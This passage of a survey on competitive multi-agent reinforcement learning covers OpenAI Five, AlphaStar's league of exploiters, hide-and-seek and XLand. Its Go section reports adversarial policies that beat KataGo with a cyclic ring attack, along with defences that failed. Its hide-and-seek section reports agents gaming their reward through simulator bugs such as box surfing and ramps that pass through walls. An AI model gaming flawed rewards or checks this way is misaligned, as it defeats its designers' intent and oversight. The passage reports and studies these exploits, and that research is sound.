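Competition also supplied only part of the curriculum. The map contains a powerful neutral monster called Roshan. Early in training the agents were too weak to beat it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. Playing against ever better opponents didn't break this habit. OpenAI solved the problem by setting Roshan's health at random, anywhere from zero to full, so that some fights were easy. The designers also randomised the heroes' starting strength, the line-ups and the items heroes bought, partly to prepare the agents for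 the variety of human play.

### Team spirit

A team of five learners has to work out whose action earned a reward. If every hero keeps only its own rewards, none has a reason to make a sacrifice for the others. If the heroes share everything, each one's reward depends mostly on what the other four did, which makes it hard to learn from. OpenAI handled this with a number τ between 0 and 1, called *team spirit*. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned itself and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

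rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

If hero A in a team of two draws off some attackers, A loses 2 points but lets hero B earn 6, so the team's average is 2.

| Team spirit τ | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The total is always 4, but A comes out ahead only if τ is above 0.5. RL makes the sacrifice more likely above that value and less likely below it.

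OpenAI started training with team spirit at τ = 0.3 and raised it to 1. In small experiments, agents with no team spirit learned fastest at first, when a hero mainly has to learn to move and fight, but agents with values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. The designers built cooperation within the team into the reward and increased its weight on a schedule, so it did not come from competition alone.

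### Surgery

While OpenAI Five trained, from June 2018 to April 2019, Dota's publisher released new versions of the game, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and information for the network to use. Starting again after every change would have cost too much, so the team developed *surgery*, a set of methods for altering a trained network without losing its skill.

A new input, such as the time until the next monsters appear, has to connect to the existing network through new weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Random weights would have added noise that disrupted what the network had learned, so OpenAI set them to zero, and the network at first behaved exactly as before. If the new input was useful, training then moved the weights away from zero. The team made a new action available in a small share of the training games and gradually raised the share to 100%.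 Surgery usually couldn't remove parts, so the network kept receiving obsolete inputs, fixed at constant values.

The team performed surgery more than twenty times, including once to move the agent to a new version of the game eight days before it played the world champions. To check how much time and computing power surgery had saved, OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Surgery had saved time while the environment was still being built, but the network that carried its skills through those changes levelled off below what a fresh one could reach. Carrying skills from one changing world to the next is central to the idea of open-ended training.

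### The champions and the public

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a team of strong players, most of them former professionals. It lost a third game in which, as OpenAI put it, the audience "adversarially selected" its heroes. Later that month it lost both its games against professional teams at The International, Dota's world championship. OpenAI concluded that the system needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its remaining hand-written rules. OpenAI never removed all of those rules, but it trained the system for much longer. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation.

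By then the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. Training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. That figure covers only the updates to the network, which Berner and colleagues put at roughly 30% of the cost. OpenAI had chosen Dota because it expected the game to require new algorithms, but a standard algorithm worked once the team ran it at a large enough scale. This result supports Sutskever's idea that self-play turns computing power into training data.

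The agent had beaten one team twice, but other players might still find weaknesses, so OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. However, human teams had abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, some of them before play began. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that the first human victory came after 459 games, and quoted Brockman as saying that nobody had found the easy exploits typical of hand-written bots.

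But before the public games, Irpan (2019) had predicted in a blog post that somebody would find a trick the agent handled badly, and one team apparently did. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that this team accounted for ten of the 42 losses. According to ONE Esports, the team won its ten games in a row by consistently "split-pushing", or attacking along several paths at once instead of fighting as a group. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing may have exposed a gap in its training. Like DeepMind's testers, these players persisted on a fixed map and found a way to beat a policy that could not adapt to them.

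The matches were also restricted. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17. The game left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items the agent bought and which abilities it improved. At every step, the agent received everything visible to its team as a list of about 16,000 numbers, whereas a human has to move the view around the map and click on things to get the same information. The agent's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the roughly 250 typical for people.

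Even OpenAI's method for choosing heroes depended on limiting the pool to 17, which allows 4,900,896 match-ups between two teams of five. The agent estimated its chance of winning each match-up in advance, and a simple search then picked the best hero at every turn. The full list of 117 heroes would allow about 22 quadrillion match-ups. Irpan pointed out that this would make the "quick hack" unworkable and require a learned method.

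### How far the skills reached

The capture-the-flag agents had trained only in teams of two, but they also played well in larger and smaller teams and in bigger mazes. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested them on a different task, in which two agents fetch flags together without opponents. The maps were new, and only the agents in the last row had trained on this task.

| Agent | Flags per match |
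|---|---|
| Self-play, fixed rewards | 9 |
| Population, fixed rewards | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, fast-and-slow network | 37 |
| The same agent design, trained only on fetching | 44 |

The full agent scored 84% as much as agents trained only on fetching, so it kept most of its ability to navigate and share the work when there was no fighting. The steady rise down the table suggests that varied partners, evolved rewards and a better network each contributed. But fetching is capture the flag with a part removed, and the agents did not have to learn any new rule. In its 2019 account, DeepMind reports early success in other Quake game modes, but describes this as an extension of the training methods and doesn't claim that agents trained on capture the flag could pick up a new mode unaided. DeepMind later included a version of capture the flag in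 XLand, a world built to contain many games.

OpenAI Five was tied much more closely to its game. Its inputs were facts about Dota and its outputs were Dota commands, so it could not play any other game. Once trained, it was also slow to master new heroes. In the early stages of training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20% compared with 17, which suggested that OpenAI had restricted the pool mostly for convenience. But when OpenAI spent several weeks extending the trained agent to as many as 25 heroes, its play with the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of players and was still below professional level by the time of the match against OG. OpenAI hadn't had time to find out why. The network may have been too small, or the new heroes may have needed better-matched opponents or more practice.

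OpenAI Five's teamwork transferred better. The system had trained only with copies of itself, but it could play alongside humans without further training, which surprised its makers. A Dota broadcaster who tried it said one of her computer teammates had sacrificed itself for her.

Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies can run in parallel. Only the training method would carry over, since each new game would need its own simulator, rewards and long training run. Generating the game experience also took a lot of computation, and the experience quickly became outdated. Using it two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. OpenAI acknowledged that collecting this much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation, although it had trained a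 robot hand in simulation and then used it to handle a physical block.

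## Why did StarCraft II need a league of opponents?

OpenAI Five learned mostly from games against its latest version. DeepMind found that self-play wasn't enough for the strategy game StarCraft II, so it built a *league*, a growing pool of opponents that included agents trained only to find weaknesses in others. The resulting program, AlphaStar, which also depended heavily on imitating humans, placed above 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019.

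### A game of scouting and counter-strategies

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the game and the program. Two players each command one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, then gathers resources, builds armies and researches new technologies. A player who loses every building loses the game.

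StarCraft II players see only the enemy units that their own units can see, so they have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. At each step, AlphaStar chooses an action, the units to carry it out, a target and when to observe the game again, which gives about 10²⁶ possible choices. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, but the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) comes only at the end.

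Strategies also form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, because each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. An agent trained by self-play tends to keep moving around these cycles, and the range of strategies it can play narrows. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will handle aircraft badly when it first tries them and lose more often, so RL makes it less likely to build them again. It would have to hit on a long and precise sequence of actions by chance to discover that aircraft are worth building. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the resulting vicious circle, in which neglected strategies seem weaker and weaker because the agent has stopped practising them.

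DeepMind found that even fictitious play, in which an agent trains against an equal mixture of all its past versions, did not produce strong agents. One problem was that the agent wasted many of its games on opponents it already beat nearly every time.

### Main agents and exploiters

DeepMind compares the league to the way people practise with friends. A useful practice partner picks a strategy that exposes a friend's flaws, whether or not it would work against anyone else. The league had twelve learning agents, which periodically added frozen copies of themselves to the pool. By the end it had created almost 900 players.

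| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 (one per race) | 3 (one per race) | 6 (two per race) |
| Opponents | Current main agents and all frozen copies | Main agents | All frozen copies |
| Adds a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating everyone in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
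| Reset | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with 25% probability |

A reset returns the agent to its starting network, which DeepMind had trained to imitate human players. A main agent plays 35% of its games against itself and 50% against the whole pool of frozen copies. The remaining 15% are against old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters, or against itself if none of these are hard for it to beat.

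A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents. Just after a reset it may lose nearly every game and learn little, so when its chance of winning is below 20% it can practise against the main agents' earlier versions. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Both kinds of exploiter can win with a trick that any prepared opponent would easily beat, so they don't have to play well in general. Once a frozen copy of the exploiter is in the pool, the main agents have to learn to counter its trick. The resets encourage exploiters to search for a different weakness each time.

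Games within the league suggest that this division of labour worked. Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that involved at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. The gap is partly because exploiters outnumbered main agents, but newer main agents also consistently beat older ones. In Balduzzi and colleagues' terms, the main agents improved at the transitive part of the game while the exploiters explored its cyclic part.

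### Choosing the next opponent

The league replaces the equal mixture of fictitious play with *prioritised fictitious self-play*. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x_B, it meets B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. By default f(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ, and a larger k concentrates the games more strongly on the opponents that A finds hardest. Take k = 2 and three opponents that A beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90, and dividing each weight by this total gives the shares in the third column.

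| A's win rate | Share under fictitious play | Share with f(x) = (1 − x)² | Share with f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The difference grows with the size of the pool. Suppose A faces 900 opponents and beats 899 of them in 95% of games, but beats one exploiter in only 10%. Under fictitious play, A would meet the exploiter about once in 900 games and could mostly ignore it. With squared weights, the exploiter gets about 26% of A's games. This pushes A to beat every opponent rather than just do well on average, which is what an equal mixture rewards.

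A weak agent could waste its time on opponents far too strong for it. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use the weights in the last column, which favour even matches. The expression x(1 − x) also appeared in the Elo model, where it made close games the most informative.

To measure what these choices contributed, DeepMind trained reduced versions of AlphaStar on one map, with Protoss against Protoss and a limit of 10 billion steps. It rated them on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores 0. Plain self-play reached 1,519, compared with 1,143 for fictitious play and 1,540 for self-play combined with prioritised matchmaking. But the self-play agent forgot more than its Elo score showed. It won an average of only 46% of games against its hardest past version, compared with 71% for the combination. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693,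 and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

### How much came from human replays

Before any competition began, DeepMind trained a network to predict human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. It then refined the network on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Without reinforcement learning, this network outranked 84% of human players.

Human play continued to guide the agents during RL. They received a penalty when their choices drifted from those of the imitation network. In some games, main agents also earned extra reward for following a strategy from a human replay, such as the order in which the player constructed the first 20 buildings and units.

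| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was worse than the game's own "very easy" bot, which scored 418. Human data added 1,391 points, about five times as much as the exploiters did. These were short runs without exploiters, and a longer one might have got further. But DeepMind wrote that even with a strong league there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a later open-source project that also combined league training with imitation learning, and added a policy search guided by hand-written rules.

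AlphaStar needed human data as well as self-play, which is a serious problem for the claim that competition in a rich enough world will suffice. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but a Go player chooses among at most a few hundred moves and can stumble on a useful one. In StarCraft, two beginners who play each other rarely do anything worth learning from. The game's richness was supposed to keep the curriculum going, but it also made the curriculum much harder to start. Imitating humans solves that problem only where there are plenty of human demonstrations, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

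### AlphaStar against people

Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips, with 16,000 games running at once. The whole league used 384 chips and ran 192,000 games at once.

In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, although TLO was not playing their usual race. That version did not have to move a camera around the map as humans do. An early prototype that had to use a camera lost a follow-up game to MaNa. The final version used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Removing the limit on actions lowered the rating of one of the reduced versions from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to control units quickly at the expense of learning varied strategies.

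The final agents played anonymously on the game's official European server and won 61 of 90 games. They were rated above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players and at Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three races. They played without the kind of restrictions on characters and items that had simplified Dota for OpenAI Five.

AlphaStar's anonymity made its rating fair, but it also made the matches an easy test of robustness. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they could not study it as the testers had studied DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents. Vinyals and colleagues say that the matches did not directly measure how exploitable the program was under repeated play. As a more limited check, they tested the main agents against 17 opponents trained to use particular strategies, such as early aircraft, and found that the agents beat more of them as training went on.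 But MaNa said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses" in the final version.

### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

Go has provided a much harsher test. KataGo is an open-source program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained *adversaries* to beat it. An adversary plays repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. In effect, it is a main exploiter trained after the main agent has finished training. It can query KataGo's network to predict replies, but it has no access to the network's weights.

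The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack.

The second adversary found a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it all. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the very last move. This *cyclic attack*, named for the ring, won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it is already much stronger than the best humans. Each search step adds one position to the possible continuations KataGo examines. With 10 million steps per move, which can take more than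 an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but the adversaries play Go so poorly that amateurs beat them. This cycle fits badly with the spinning-top picture, in which cycles fade away among very strong players. But the experiments behind that picture used agents that had not been trained to look for blind spots, so they were unlikely to reveal cycles like this one.

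Humans can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of their games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attack also works on other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and human players have since beaten both with the same method.

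Self-play probably missed the flaw because a copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same way as the original. If both players evaluate a vulnerable ring as safe, neither attacks it, and the mistake doesn't lose any games in training. An equally matched opponent gives the strongest learning signal about the positions that arise, but games against it may never produce the positions that expose this flaw.

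### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further until it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others, and found that new cyclic attacks beat all three. The second defence was to train an attacker and a defender alternately for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly.

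| Defended program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions in training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. Against the December 2023 network, the attacker's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 search steps, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI. But an attacker using a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, won 91% of games against the same network at 512 search steps.

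The nine-round experiment is the closest to an autocurriculum, and its result is the most discouraging for the idea. The final defender could beat the attackers from all eight earlier rounds. But when Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 search steps, though only 4% at 4,096. All the attackers in the arms race had used variations on the ring, which a human would find about equally easy to answer. The defender learned to answer each variation without learning what they had in common.

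Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, since changing the network's design did not remove it. They do not rule out a more general fault in deep learning. The nine rounds give some reason to suspect one, because that defender had faced ring attacks many times and still generalised poorly. A wider range of opponents would help only if the network could generalise from them.

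Both teams suggest trying populations of agents, including methods such as AlphaStar's league or response oracles, but neither tested a full league in Go. A Go league that copied AlphaStar too closely might miss such flaws. AlphaStar's exploiters started from human play, while Wang and colleagues started their adversaries from random networks, partly to encourage them to explore. An exploiter that stays close to human habits could easily miss a style of play that usually loses but beats one particular program.

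There was no clear sign of a solution by late 2026. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack as evidence that agents trained by multi-agent RL are easy to fool. It presents MADRID, which searches for situations where such agents blunder and doesn't require training an adversary. This could reduce the computation needed to find flaws, which matters because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them in the nine-round experiment. KataGo switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. In its announcements, the project describes these networks as stronger and more efficient but reports no tests against cyclic attacks. The earlier vision transformer failed to resist such attacks, which is a reason to doubt that the change alone will make KataGo immune.

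In ordinary play, KataGo remains very hard to beat. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1, but with a two-stone head start. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo made up seven points. The Go expert on Wang's team had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

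## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn?

Capture the flag, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Go were designed for people to play. For hide-and-seek, OpenAI's researchers built their own world in a physics simulator to see what competition would lead agents to do. The agents went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, the last two of which the researchers had not expected. But the agents' skills were of little use outside the game.

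### The game

Each team has one to three players. The loose objects are ramps and boxes, and some of the boxes are long enough to serve as walls. A program generates a new layout of fixed walls and rooms for each game. Once an agent has locked an object, the other team cannot move it. An agent receives information only about things in front of it that are not hidden behind something else. A game lasts 240 steps, and the first 96 are the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move.

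Each team shares its reward, so all the hiders lose a point if one is seen, and each benefits from helping to hide the others. OpenAI trained the agents by self-play, with the same algorithm it had used for OpenAI Five.

### Six stages

At first the agents moved at random. Seekers soon learned to chase and hiders to run away, but running rarely kept a hider out of sight for long. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build forts. During the preparation phase they pushed boxes into doorways or against walls and locked them there. A sealed fort earned the hiders a point at every step for the rest of the game, however well the seekers chased.

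The seekers now needed another way in. The arena had always contained ramps, but moving one was a waste of time while the hiders were out in the open. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a fort, climb it and jump inside. This may have taken so long because they earned nothing until the whole sequence succeeded. After only 10 million more episodes, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building the fort. They probably learned this quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock boxes.

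The researchers thought this fourth stage would be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But about 270 million episodes later, at around 380 million, the seekers began to push an unlocked box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the fort. OpenAI called this *box surfing*. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before the seekers could move, after 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

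Each stage after the first is a response to the one before, as the theory of autocurricula predicts. Box surfing appeared only after a long wait, which also shows how hard it is to tell by watching the agents whether such a process has finished.

### What the stages required

The sequence depended on the amount of computing power. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports a separate measurement in which agents needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage, ramp defence. Those runs used a batch size of 64,000, which is the number of short stretches of play used for each update to the network. Halving the batch size slowed training but hardly changed the number of episodes needed. With batch sizes of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the episodes allotted, although the game and the algorithm were the same.

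Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that the full run of nearly 500 million games took five days, with about 4,000 games running at once. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) later rebuilt the environment to run on a graphics processor and reached over 1.9 million steps a second on a single one. At that rate, simulating the roughly 32 billion steps that preceded ramp defence would take less than five hours, not counting the time needed to update the network.

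The stages also depended on variety that the designers built into the arena. When they randomised less of it, fewer stages appeared and some strategies were cruder. For example, hiders might run away holding a box as a shield.

Training through competition was not very efficient either. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* that self-play supplies suitable opponents but still starts every game from the beginning. They illustrate the problem with a chain of n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which Player 1 scores only by winning every round. If both players choose at random, this happens once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds, so the learner rarely gets a reward. If training starts with the last round alone, then moves to the last two and so on, the experience needed grows only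 in proportion to n.

Chen and colleagues, including one of the designers of hide-and-seek, applied the same idea to that game. Their algorithm stores situations from earlier games and restarts play from those where its estimate of the outcome is changing quickly or is very uncertain. For instance, while hiders are learning to build forts, it often starts them next to a box. In a simpler version of the game, agents trained this way needed half as much experience to go through the first four stages as agents trained by ordinary self-play.

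A small replication achieved much less. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, trained agents that could fly. Hiders that started in the full arena learned only to run away. They learned to block doors and windows when the researchers rewarded them for it and led them through four levels of difficulty. But the comparison run lasted only 3.3 million steps, about 14,000 of OpenAI's games, so it is weak evidence of what competition alone would have produced with more time.

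### Competition compared with curiosity

Another way to get agents to learn without setting them tasks is to reward them for novelty. OpenAI tried this in the same world, with agents that counted how often they had visited each situation and got larger rewards for reaching rare ones.

The results depended on which features defined a situation. When only the boxes' positions on the floor counted, agents learned to move boxes around, since each new arrangement earned a reward. When features such as rotation, speed and the agents' own positions also counted, agents moved the boxes much less. An agent can then find novelty almost anywhere, perhaps just by turning round. Somebody has to decide in advance which features of the world are interesting if curiosity is to produce useful behaviour.

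The hide-and-seek agents didn't need that help, and OpenAI concluded that competition would be better at producing skills that matter to humans as worlds became more complex. The comparison supports competition over this simple kind of curiosity. But the designers' choice of game also favoured recognisable behaviour, because walls and shelters are valuable in hide-and-seek, while a curious agent has no reason to prefer a shelter to any other pile of boxes.

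### Five tests of transfer

To test whether the agents had learned anything more general, the researchers trained them further on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents first trained by curiosity and with networks trained from scratch.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of starting from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than starting from curiosity |
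| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Work out the order in which to lock four boxes, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

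The last result most undermines the idea that the agents learned general skills. The hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters, but this gave them no advantage when they had to use familiar objects for a new purpose, building a shelter around a cylinder. The capture-the-flag agents had done much better at fetching flags without opponents, but they could keep doing most of what they had done before.

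The researchers blamed "entangled" skills. They thought the network had not stored precise box placement as a separate skill that it could use for other purposes. They suspected that even the three small gains came from reusing the network's representation of objects rather than its skills. They expected more diverse environments, which force agents to use each skill in many contexts, to produce more general skills. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and a better network or learning algorithm might also have helped.

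It is easier to transfer existing knowledge to hide-and-seek than to transfer what agents learn there to other tasks. In *AgentGarten* (2026), AI models already trained on web data play a version with one hider and one seeker, who take turns. They see the world through images and act by writing short programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews what happened and writes notes for the next round. The hiders were building shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). OpenAI's agents had needed about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively.

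*AgentGarten* warns against treating these figures as a ratio of learning efficiency, because its models already knew what ramps and shelters were and only had to work out how to use them in this world. OpenAI's agents began with random networks and had to discover through competition that a ramp was useful.

### How much did they invent?

Much of the public reaction saw the experiment as open-ended invention. Quanta Magazine called the game "open-ended" and wrote in its headline that machines had invented new tools. Danny Lange, then head of AI at the game software company Unity, asked about agents that could create tools, "Would they invent a ladder?" Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the agents had taught themselves to make their own tools.

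The designers gave the hide-and-seek agents boxes and ramps, and the ability to grab and lock them. The agents found uses for these objects and arranged them into forts, which is impressive because nobody rewarded them for it, but they could not make a new kind of object or add a rule to the game.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes the game's strategy space as "inherently bounded" and says that the game in its current form will probably not go beyond the six stages. Its case for open-ended growth extrapolates from this game to richer worlds. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told Quanta Magazine that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

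Some outside researchers were unimpressed for other reasons. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss company Nnaisense saw no groundbreaking methods and asked whether the result was surprising after Dota and StarCraft. His criticism of the algorithm is fair, since OpenAI deliberately used a standard one. But people had already worked out strategies for those games, whereas OpenAI's researchers did not know that their own world allowed box surfing. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aimed to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them animals' ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The transfer tests suggest that it had fitted them to one niche.

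### Exploiting the physics

Box surfing works because of a flaw in the simulation. An agent's movement action applies a force to its own body even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent grips a box while standing on it, the force moves the box too. For a person, this would be like standing in a cart and trying to move it by pushing on the handle.

The agents found several other exploits. In early versions, the arena had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, recounts that the hiders would grab a wall and run away with it forever, using it to block the seekers' view. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty for going too far outside it. Later, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the outer wall and disappeared. Seekers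 learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Tech Monitor (2019).

RL reinforces a bug exploit that earns reward as readily as a clever strategy. Competition adds pressure to find bugs, because each side keeps closing off the other's ordinary ways of winning. Once the hiders had locked the ramps, seekers that played as intended had little chance against a good fort, so they stood to gain a lot of reward from any flaw that got them inside.

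Competition can correct flaws like these only if the losing side has some way to respond. Box surfing prolonged the autocurriculum because the hiders could counter it by locking the boxes. The seekers had no response to hiders who ran away forever behind a wall, so the hiders always won, and the autocurriculum would have ended there if the designers hadn't changed the world.

The exploits also complicate the count of six stages. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* presents box surfing as the fifth stage, but also lists it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent. Without the mistake in the environment that allowed box surfing, the fifth and sixth stages, which looked the most open-ended, would not have occurred in this form. The researchers' original guess that ramp defence was the final stage might then have been correct.

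Here the mistakes were harmless and easy to spot, since anyone watching a replay can see an agent gliding on a box, but the designers still found them only after the agents had. Dharna and colleagues take this as evidence that environments have to be repaired repeatedly as they are built. They also argue that models trained on internet-scale data can make such failures worse, a problem that now affects the training of language-model agents. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers named generating environments without such loopholes as an important direction for future research.

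## Did training across XLand's many games produce general agents?

OpenAI's researchers expected more varied environments to give agents reusable skills. In July 2021, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team reported a large test of this idea in XLand, a simulated world that generates its own games. After training on about 700,000 games, the agents could play many they had never encountered, including simple versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But XLand assembles all its games from the same few parts, and several of the agents' failures were on tasks that broke a pattern present throughout their training.

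### How XLand builds a task

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define a task as a combination of:

- a *world*, meaning the terrain and the starting positions of players and objects
- a *game*, which consists of one goal for each player
- the *co-players*, meaning the policies that control the other one or two players.

A program builds the terrain from tiles, with floors at several heights and ramps between them, and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Players can carry objects, and each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. A player earns one point for every step in which its goal is met, so the maximum score is 900.

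Goals consist of *predicates*, statements that are true or false at a given moment. A predicate applies one of four relations (near, on, see, hold) to players, objects or coloured floors, which gives 212 predicates. Up to three predicates joined by "and" form an option, and up to three options joined by "or" form a goal. For example, a player might have to "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube, or stand on the orange floor".

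Hide-and-seek needs only one predicate per player, each written from that player's point of view:

- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not see(opponent, me)

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes a symmetric version in which both players have the same goal:

see(me, opponent) **and** not see(opponent, me)

In this game, two players who face each other both score nothing, and a player earns points by watching the other from behind. If both players instead have the same goal about objects, such as bringing a sphere and a pyramid together, the game is fully cooperative. Players know only their own goals. With about 200 predicates, this small language can express more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

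### Choosing tasks the agent can learn from

Most tasks drawn at random from such a large space are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The system therefore tries out each candidate task first. The agent plays ten episodes, a player that acts at random does the same, and the task has to pass three filters:

- **Not already solved:** the agent rarely gets a high score.
- **Better than random play:** the agent nearly always beats the random player by some margin.
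- **Not won by random play:** the random player's average score is low.

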